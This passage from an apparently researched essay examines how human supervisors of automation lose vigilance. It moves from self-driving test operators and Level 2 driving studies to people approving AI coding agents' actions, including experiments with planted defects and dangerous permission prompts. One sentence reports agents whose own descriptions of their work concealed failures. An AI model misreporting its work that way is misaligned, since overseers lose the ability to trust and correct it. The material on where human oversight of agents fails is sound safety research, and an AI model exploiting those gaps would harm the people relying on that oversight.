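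Where drivers looked earlier in the drive still mattered. A further analysis of the same drivers found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous half-hour. Even in the 13.5 to 12 seconds before the object, the drivers who crashed were looking at the road about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the others. Someone who looks up only when the car ahead does something odd may see the object in time but have little idea of what their own car usually does in such cases. The phrase "eyes on threat" in the title of Victor and colleagues' paper is therefore accurate about the final seconds but does not describe the whole drive well.

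One weakness of the test-track experiments is that nobody drove the same course by hand, so some of the 28 per cent might have crashed anyway. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, included manual driving for comparison. In all three events where the hazard developed, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and closer to a collision, under Level 2 automation than in manual driving. But they did not reliably look at the hazards any later. The only significant difference in when they first looked was in one event where the hazard never developed, and the researchers suspect it was due to chance. This is the same pattern as on the Swedish track.

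### Whether the good record was to blame

Victor and colleagues gave every driver a reliable car for the same half-hour. Their experiments show how many people failed to act, but not whether the same people would have done better after two minutes or with a car that drove badly. The evidence that the car's good record caused the failures is indirect. One driver who crashed explained that "the car had acted error-free during the drive thus far". Others gave reasons unrelated to the drive, such as assuming that the car would not be ready for use if it could not handle such a situation. Those people may have trusted the car just as much when they got in.

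The trust scores are also hard to interpret because participants gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit a rubbish bag may excuse herself by saying that she trusted the car completely, while one who has just steered round it may remember having doubts. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), whom they cite, provide better evidence that trust matters. Their experiment varied trust by introducing the automation to drivers in different ways, and high trust led to more collisions. What people hear about a system can therefore affect how they supervise it, even before it has a record.

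Only a few experiments bear on the length of the record. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, reports that in simulator studies people drive worse after a spell of automation, responding later and making more violent avoidance manoeuvres, and that longer spells seem to make this worse. The paper adds that the extent of this effect in real-world driving is unknown. These findings also concern how well a driver handles the car after taking over, rather than whether she notices that she needs to.

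An earlier failure did not clearly help drivers respond to a later one. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 6 of the 16 participants did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. About the same share of trained drivers who saw no drift hit it, but the comparison is rough because the groups' training differed. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not carry over to another, or that drivers regained their trust within 15 minutes. The car also eventually steered itself back, which may have taught drivers who did nothing that they did not need to act.

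Drivers can still react quickly when using automation. In two simulator experiments with 24 and 27 drivers, participants needed to intervene about once every three minutes. They responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a car braking in front, but often failed to react when the automation failed. A possible explanation is that a driver who sees a stop sign knows what to do regardless of what the car is doing, whereas a failure of the automation may be noticeable only because the car does not do something.

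The most recent studies focus on silent failures but make them frequent. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a simulator to compare displays that show what the car has detected and what it plans to do. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation steered towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers had warned participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. Test operators hear a similar warning in their first week. Drivers whose car fails on every trip never get the chance to grow complacent, so these studies can show how warned, wary people respond to a failure but not how a long period without failures changes them.

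### How close this comes to a test operator's job

Driving experiments are closer to the operator's job than watching gauges on a screen because they impose a real deadline, set by the car's speed. On a track, the driver also feels the car move, and hears and sees it behave normally until the last moment. Simulators can add hazards too dangerous to stage with real people. In half of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, a parked car, an advertising board or a row of trees hid the hazard at first, so the driver had to anticipate it from the surroundings.

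Competing tasks also seem to worsen performance in a car, as they did on the screen. Wang and colleagues report that Louw and others found that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and drifted out of the lane more after silent steering failures. The Volvo experiments did not test this. Their participants could not use phones, had two members of the research team in the car and had to rate their own sleepiness about every six minutes. These conditions probably kept them more alert than an operator alone at night with a phone within reach.

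Other features of the experiment may have made crashes more likely. Some participants said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous in a controlled test, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had deliberately chosen not to intervene. Drivers would not think the same about hitting a pedestrian. Pipkorn and colleagues note that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to make such a test more realistic without putting people at risk of a real crash. The 28 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a paid operator would fail to act, with some biases raising it and others lowering it.

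None of the drivers in these experiments supervised the same car for weeks. Researchers could not measure the effect of months of watching by testing the same people repeatedly, because after the first rubbish bag they would be looking out for another. Each length of experience would need a separate group, with about 75 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the crash rate from 28 to 50 per cent. If one group met the object after half an hour and the other after a month of full-time watching, the second group alone would need about six working years of watching in total.

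## What happens on public roads

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras to ordinary cars and record the road, the driver and the controls. People make their own journeys for weeks with no experimenter aboard. Researchers who cannot afford month-long experiments can run these studies, and only studies like these follow supervisors long enough to show habits changing. Because researchers do not control when the car errs or where people drive it, they can describe a change in behaviour much more easily than they can explain it. Nearly all the drivers they have filmed are private motorists in Level 2 cars.

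### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 as their own car for four weeks. It had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds automatic steering within the lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics, such as a phone, or had both hands off the wheel.

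At first, the volunteers were disengaged about as often with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. With adaptive cruise control alone, disengagement stayed at or below the manual level, so the automatic steering seems to have caused the increase.

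Ten drivers is a very small sample. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed their data and added 19 drivers who had driven the same two cars later. Analysts noted from the video when drivers did something that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's screen, eating or grooming. The analysis covered only driving on motorways and similar roads. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on these activities.

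| When they took part | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| 2017–18 (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| 2018–19 (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled over time among the 2016–17 and 2017–18 drivers. The 2018–19 drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning, and this hardly changed.

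The tripling is based on very little driving. The 20 people who took part before 2018–19 used Pilot Assist for only 5.6 hours in the analysed video, an average of 17 minutes each over four weeks. The 2017–18 drivers used it for a total of 0.6 hours in their last two weeks, and were distracted for 24.7 per cent of that time, or about nine minutes. Almost all of those nine minutes went on eating, drinking, grooming and similar activities, so a few meals at the wheel could account for them. The researchers estimated that these drivers' odds of being distracted were 4.4 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 16. For the 2016–17 drivers, the plausible range included no change.

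The 2018–19 drivers used Pilot Assist for nearly three hours each, so their figures are more reliable. They may have relaxed within their first few trips, too early for a comparison between fortnights to show it. But they drove more than twice as much as the earlier drivers, and Volvo had updated the steering software twice by then. Their training also emphasised the system's benefits, and a researcher demonstrated it first, whereas the earlier drivers heard mainly about its limits. Given the simulator evidence that an introduction can raise or lower trust, the training is a plausible reason for their inattention, but the trial cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

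All of these drivers were beginners compared with professional test operators, who spend more time supervising a car in their first shift than any of the three groups averaged in a month.

### Studies that found no increase

*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), a much larger study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found no sign that automation distracted drivers. The researchers lent cars of five makes to 120 people around Washington, DC, for four weeks each. Participants drove 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both automatic steering and speed control on. They did other things at the wheel about as often with the systems on as with them off, and looked away from the road for similar amounts of time. The researchers recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and the rate did not depend on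 whether the systems were on.

The drivers also responded well when the car asked them to take the wheel. Their hands were off it in 118 of the 449 requests examined, and in those cases they reacted in 0.94 seconds on average. Some took much longer, but the video showed them watching the road in light traffic and deliberately waiting to see what the system would do, often while explaining it to a passenger.

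The results may differ partly because Russell and colleagues mainly compared driving with and without the systems, not early weeks with late ones. Reagan's drivers of 2016–17 and 2017–18 were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted later. Over all four weeks combined, both groups were distracted for about 11 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist and 12 to 14 per cent when driving manually. Anyone looking only at those totals would have concluded that the automation was harmless. Russell and colleagues' result therefore does not rule out a decline over time, though they did ask drivers about trust each week and found little change in their trust in the steering.

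Drivers may also grow careless because they have got used to the car rather than to its automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found that people did more secondary tasks as they became familiar with a research vehicle, whether or not the automation was on. The IIHS trial gives this some support, since its 2018–19 drivers had 53 per cent higher odds of distraction while driving manually in the second fortnight than in the first. Any study of whether distraction grows as people use automation therefore needs to film the same people driving without it as well. Operators whose job is to watch the car have no such manual driving for comparison.

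Comparing experienced users with beginners avoids the wait, but the two groups may differ in more than experience. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) made this comparison for the AAA Foundation. According to eDriving's *Familiarity with advanced driver assist tech can influence distracted driving*, drivers used to the technology were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with it on as with it off, while newcomers were less likely to be distracted with it on. The pattern matches the change over four weeks in the IIHS trial. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, where the researchers worked, concludes that experience "results in overtrust and overreliance". A comparison of different people can't justify that conclusion, because long-time users may have wanted such systems because they liked doing other things at the wheel.

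### Where people switch it on

Drivers decide when to use a Level 2 system, and they choose easy conditions. Russell and colleagues found that people used the systems less in heavy traffic, in rain and off the interstates. A driver who checks her phone on a clear, straight road with Pilot Assist on might have checked it there anyway. The IIHS researchers reduced this problem by comparing only motorway driving, but traffic and difficulty vary on motorways too.

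Testing the same people on the same roads is a better solution. Reagan and colleagues describe an experiment in which McDonnell and others measured drivers' workload before and after six weeks of using partial automation. After the six weeks, workload with the system on had fallen on a simple stretch of interstate but not on a more complex one. Familiarity might therefore make supervisors relax mainly on simple roads. Vasquez's loop in Tempe was a city street rather than an interstate, but after 73 laps she probably found it simple too.

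### Learning the rhythm of the reminders

Level 2 cars issue reminders when they detect that the driver has stopped paying attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to these reminders. Fourteen drivers who had never used partial automation each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and they covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot in total.

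The car monitored attention by sensing slight turns of the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a small icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen. A driver who did not respond then heard tones. If the driver still did not respond, the car eventually slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

| Week | Silent first alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts (total) |
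|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers were setting off the silent alert about once every three miles, 26 per cent more often than in the first. But they had become 64 per cent less likely to let it escalate, because they had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

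The alerts are a poor measure of attention. In about half of the cases where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the silent alert began, because a light touch does not turn the wheel and so does not prevent the alert. Some of these drivers may have been watching the road carefully. The video is better evidence that attention declined. In the periods around the silent alerts, the share of time that drivers had no hand on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. They also looked away from the road more and spent more time on activities unrelated to driving.

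These drivers answered a silent icon within about three seconds on average, so they must have been glancing at the screen often. They were still monitoring the car, and had become better at noticing its prompts, which is a different skill from noticing a stopped lorry. A supervisor can therefore get faster at responding to prompts while becoming less attentive to the system's mistakes.

The researchers examined only the alerts and the ten seconds on either side, so they did not measure how attentive people were between alerts. About a third of the silent alerts had no usable record of where the driver was looking, often because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses. The study had 14 drivers, 12 of them men, so one unusual driver can have a large effect on the results.

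### Looking away and taking over

The most favourable result for human supervisors comes from an earlier MIT study of Tesla drivers, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). Lex Fridman and colleagues analysed recordings in which drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 per cent of their miles. Among 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, they found 8,729 "tricky situations", in which the driver had to deal with something that might have become dangerous. Several people annotated each situation and discussed it until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that the driver had done so in every case. The researchers call this functional vigilance.

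Slashdot's *MIT Study* gives a slightly different count of 8,682 situations over 323,384 miles. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 per cent of them and responded in good time in another 4.5 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent were classed as "other", and none involved a late response or a missed hazard.

The method made missed hazards hard to find. The researchers started from moments when Autopilot disengaged, usually because the driver took over. A driver who missed a hazard would not take over, so the moment would not enter the sample if the car coped or the hazard passed. If the car did not cope, it might crash, and the recordings contained no crashes. The study therefore provides good evidence that drivers who took over did so early enough, but little evidence of how often drivers failed to notice that they should.

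Drivers also had to correct Autopilot often in those years. Fridman's drivers covered about 112,500 miles on it and met a tricky situation roughly once every 13 miles. According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the researchers acknowledged that experience of the system's shortcomings may have helped keep drivers vigilant. People in laboratory studies also generally monitored better when failures were common. The finding of high vigilance may not apply to a car that drives 10,000 miles between errors, even if it holds for one that needs correcting several times an hour.

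The Drive's article is an opinion piece by Edward Niedermeyer, who discloses that Fridman blocked him on Twitter after he criticised Fridman's work. Niedermeyer mainly objects to the choice of drivers. Some were Tesla owners recruited through online forums, flyers and word of mouth, and he suspects that enthusiasts, some of whom may have owned Tesla shares, were on their best behaviour for the cameras. Others borrowed MIT's cars after researchers had checked their driving records and given them more training than a buyer receives. He has no direct evidence that any of them drove more carefully for the cameras, and researchers cited by Russell and colleagues found that drivers get used to cameras in less than an hour. But volunteers for such a study could easily be more careful than other drivers, and watching them for longer would not remove that difference.

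In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues, a different group at MIT, studied 16 Tesla owners on motorways in light traffic. As soon as the drivers switched Autopilot on, they glanced down or at the central screen more and drove hands-free more often. The immediate effect suggests that drivers do not need a long spell of automation to relax. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off and found that glances away from the road lasted longer with Autopilot on.

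These results are compatible with Fridman's. Drivers tend to look away when they see nothing threatening ahead, and most of the time they look back before anything happens. A long glance becomes dangerous only if a hazard appears during it, which might not happen for hundreds of thousands of miles. Someone counting timely takeovers would have judged even Vasquez vigilant until the last few seconds of her second lap.

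### What crash investigators found

Crash investigations cover cases that the field studies are too small to include. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. Neither he nor the car had braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in those 37 minutes the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on automation. It also said that Autopilot's design had allowed him to stay disengaged for long periods.

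In January 2018 another Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked on a motorway in Culver City, California, at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The vehicle in front of the Tesla had just changed lanes, and the Tesla sped up into the gap, much like the situation Volvo's researchers staged on their track. In nearly 14 minutes of continuous Autopilot use before the crash, the car had sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for 51 seconds. The NTSB again cited inattention and overreliance, along with the system's design.

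The figures for hands on the wheel are weak evidence of where the drivers were looking. They come from the same kind of steering sensor that often failed to detect the hands of Mueller's drivers. Even an accurate sensor would not have shown whether Brown was looking at something else or was watching the road and waiting for the car to act, as several of the people who hit the rubbish bag on the test track were. Unlike Uber's car, neither Brown's car nor the other driver's had a camera recording the driver's eyes.

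NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not in use or not relevant. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In 59 of the crashes NHTSA examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

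Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 for a software update meant to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

Other makers have had similar crashes, so the problem does not depend on one company's steering sensor. Ford's BlueCruise lets people take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es on BlueCruise ran into stationary cars at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total, and the NTSB opened investigations into both. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) note that fatal collisions involving Autopilot and BlueCruise have made drivers' responsibility for these systems a prominent question.

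### Crashes without a denominator

The 211 collisions show that many drivers failed to act although they had time. To calculate a catch rate, we would also need to know how often other drivers did act, and nobody records that. If tricky situations arise every 13 miles, as Fridman's figure suggests, a billion miles on Autopilot would contain about 77 million of them, and Tesla's customers had driven several billion miles. Most of those situations would probably not have ended in a crash even if the driver had done nothing, so dividing 211 by such a total would make supervisors look much better than they are. Without knowing how many situations were dangerous, we cannot tell whether drivers caught 90 per cent of the failures that mattered or 99.99 per cent.

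The crash count is also incomplete. Tesla's cars mostly send automatic reports only for crashes severe enough to fire an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in about 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record.

Dividing crashes by miles instead of failures leads to a different error, because people use Level 2 systems mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in towns. Even a system that did nothing would look safer than manual driving if researchers compared its miles with everyone else's. Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation, and they point out that the fatal crashes selected for investigation are not representative.

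Crash counts also cannot show that experience makes drivers complacent. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that serious accidents almost always involve an experienced user, and that the problem is "more one of complacency, like we get too used to it". He may be right, but experienced users drive most of the Autopilot miles, so they would have most of the crashes even if experience had no effect. To test his explanation, Tesla would need to compare crashes per mile on similar roads among drivers with a month, a year and several years of use, which it has the data to do.

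### Test operators since Tempe

Companies have published almost nothing about how closely their test operators watch the road, although many test cars have cameras that could measure it. Most public information comes from disengagement reports, in which developers list each time a car left autonomous mode during testing. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (automated driving systems), published by the US Department of Transportation in 2024, analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023. On average, the human driver initiated 86 per cent of disengagements, and the system initiated the rest.

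This proves that some operators were paying attention, since someone who never looked up would not take over. The department also found that some drivers had taken over out of caution, before anything went wrong. But the reports share the weakness of Fridman's sample, because they record the takeovers that happened and not those that should have. If an operator's takeovers fell by half in a year, the car might have improved or she might have stopped noticing its errors. The reports rarely show which explanation is right, because testers gave distinct descriptions of disengagements in only 4 per cent of the reports.

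News reports occasionally reveal an individual lapse. In June 2018, three months after Herzberg's death, a Waymo test operator working alone fell asleep on a motorway in Mountain View, California. According to the technology news site The Information, he accidentally touched the accelerator, which switched off the driving system, and the minivan hit the central reservation. Nobody was hurt. As in Tempe, the lapse became known only because the car crashed.

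The most informative company evidence dates from about 2013, when Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways and filmed the drivers. Waymo's chief executive told reporters in 2017 that the footage had shown people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph, and that the company had abandoned plans for a system that relied on drivers to take over. Those employees were commuters rather than professional operators, and Google never published figures for how many lapsed or how soon. Still, these lapses happened even though the employees knew that the car was experimental and that they were being filmed.

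Robotaxi services have created a new version of the supervisor's job. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee, called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. The monitor can stop the car but cannot reach the pedals or steer normally, so he has to notice a problem early enough that stopping will resolve it. Passengers have posted videos of monitors intervening, but these show only that those monitors were paying attention at those moments. Developers must report crashes to NHTSA, but the reports describe the collision and the damage, not where the monitor was looking beforehand.

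A company could largely answer whether attention declines with time on the job by comparing recordings of operators with different lengths of service, as Uber could have done. It would need to pick random minutes from shifts on the same routes. Comparing each operator with her own earlier recordings would also show whether any difference arose because careless people stayed in the job longer.

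## People who supervise AI agents

Developers of software agents have published more about the people who supervise those agents than carmakers have about test operators, because every approval, refusal and interruption is logged. Anthropic, an AI company, has analysed such logs from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on its user's computer. Other researchers have planted errors in an agent's work and counted how many people caught them. Most of this evidence concerns programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily.

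### How the job differs from watching a road

Unlike a test operator, a person supervising an AI agent is usually prompted to review something. Some agents stop before each potentially harmful step, such as running a command, and wait for approval. Others complete the task alone and hand over the result. In programming, that result is often a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before merging them into the shared code.

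Neither arrangement usually sets a fixed deadline, so the supervisor, unlike the drivers on the Volvo test track, rarely misses an error by being a second late. She is more likely to miss it because she stopped looking too soon or looked at the wrong thing. She is still under some time pressure, since an agent waiting for approval does no work and a colleague may want the code. People can also undo many of an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's public interface were irreversible, although it relied on Claude to classify them. If a mistake is easy to undo, a supervisor can reasonably check less often than a test operator should.

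Anyone watching can see a car drift towards a lorry, but faulty code may run, pass its tests and look tidy. Agents also describe their own work, which test cars do not, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which those descriptions concealed failures.

People who supervise AI agents also have a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction set off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and that a typical session had about four instructions. Reading all of that output at 240 words a minute would take about 40 minutes, and much of it is code, which takes longer to understand than prose. A vehicle operator cannot fall behind in this way, because she only has to watch the road as it goes by.

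Finally, the person supervising an agent is usually also its user. Mitchell and colleagues point out that she has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Every careful check delays the work she wants finished, whereas a test operator's shift doesn't end any earlier if he ignores the car's mistakes.

### Programmers and silent defects

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Several said that they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. One had checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job, much as the attention-allocation model predicts. Another watched YouTube while an agent wrote code. Some knew that they were not checking,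 while others realised only when something went wrong, as when one user found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

Interviews depend on people remembering their own inattention, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's first answer was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not prove that the code met every requirement.

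In one task, an agent had to write code to keep a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39 per cent). The rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the refunds task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The table shows how far participants got.

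| Number of silent-defect tasks in which participants | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it (including two found by another route) | 10 | 18 |

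Nearly all participants checked something, but in about a third of the tasks they made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. Five times, a participant produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Supervisors can therefore make an effort to check and still catch little, so "monitoring too little" does not fully describe the problem. The students in the 1989 radar experiment had a similar difficulty when they had to compare numbers rather than spot three Xs.

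Participants' confidence was almost no help in predicting whether they had missed a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking nearly a point more thorough on the task where they caught it.

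The researchers also recorded gaze with smart glasses. Across all the tasks, people who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often, but the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another made more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure either. A camera in a car can detect that the driver is not looking at the road, but a programmer who misses a defect is often looking straight at it.

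Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. They also went without typing for a larger share of the time on successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code after they had found the fault, so making people spend longer might not help them find more faults.

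Knowledge of Python helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowing how to work with an agent and knowing enough to judge its output seem to be separate skills, and supervising an agent can greatly improve the first without improving the second.

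Detection was poor in this experiment, but there was no evidence that it declined. Participants did better in the second round, after the researchers showed them their first-round results. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Real supervisors who miss a silent defect seldom receive such feedback and may never find out.

There is some evidence that a visible failure makes people more alert, but it is hard to interpret. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that alertness faded after one correct task, and call this evidence preliminary. If alertness had simply faded, people should have returned to the 39 per cent rate they achieved before any visible failure, not dropped to 9 per cent. Only six people had a correct task in between,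 and those six may just have been worse at finding defects.

The agent's first answer was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. No one would consider letting such an agent act alone, and supervisors of better agents have less reason to expect an error. But the tasks were exercises that at least one participant saw as low-stakes, and people may check more carefully when the code is their own.

### Approving one action at a time

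Answering an approval prompt takes less effort than finding a fault in finished code, but the prompt may not contain enough information to answer well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, they approved 92 per cent of the safe requests and 55 per cent of the unsafe ones (66 of 120). When the prompt also showed a log of earlier actions, they approved 39 of the 120 unsafe requests. Many of the original mistakes therefore came from not knowing what the action would lead to, and closer attention to the prompt would not have prevented them. The results do not show whether people's judgement got worse over time.

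In ordinary use, people approve almost all of an agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone cannot show that, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 per cent if 97 requests in 100 were harmless. Judging whether users are attentive requires knowing how they respond to dangerous requests, which the logs do not identify.

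Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor running the study recorded the answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

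This is the clearest sign so far that people who approve an agent's actions get worse at spotting dangerous ones within a session. The test gave each person a single failure, as Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment did, but it had far more people. But the fall could have a different cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one arrived, and they might have missed it at any point. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor assigned the dangerous command's position at random and kept the testers' pace comparable.

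Even the early catch rate was very low, so most of the failure did not depend on long sessions. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, which may have made them careless from the start. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automatic check would replace most prompts. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. A developer working on her own project might catch more bad commands than the testers did, but she would have to catch several times as many for manual approval to look like good protection.

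### What users change as they gain experience

Claude Code asked users to approve each action, unless they changed the setting, until August 2026, when Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In February 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (one instruction and the work that follows it), compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

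These trends could mean that users stop checking as they come to trust the agent, or that they stop approving trivial steps and save their attention for moments that need it. Anthropic favoured the second reading, describing the interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". Six months later, when it was promoting its automatic check, it emphasised users who approve by reflex. The two publications used different data, and both readings could be right, for different users or for the same user on different days.

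The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it appears. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who has switched prompts off can only interrupt. If each turn raises two prompts and a new user refuses 3 per cent of them, she refuses something in about 6 per cent of turns, which is more than the whole rise in interruptions. So an experienced user could interrupt more often than a beginner but step in less often overall. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more cautious than Anthropic and reported that experienced users did not intervene much more often.

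Most interruptions do not involve catching a mistake. When Claude sorted a sample by reason, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements.

People who check selectively should scrutinise a decision more closely when it matters more. The evidence that they do is mixed. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan settles what the agent will do over many steps, so reading the plan and approving the steps with little scrutiny could be a sensible use of time. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, without having found an error in it. The approach also relies on the agent following its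 plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

Users also interrupted more often when tasks were complex. On Anthropic's public interface, however, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That is reasonable, but it means people see a smaller share of the steps on tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

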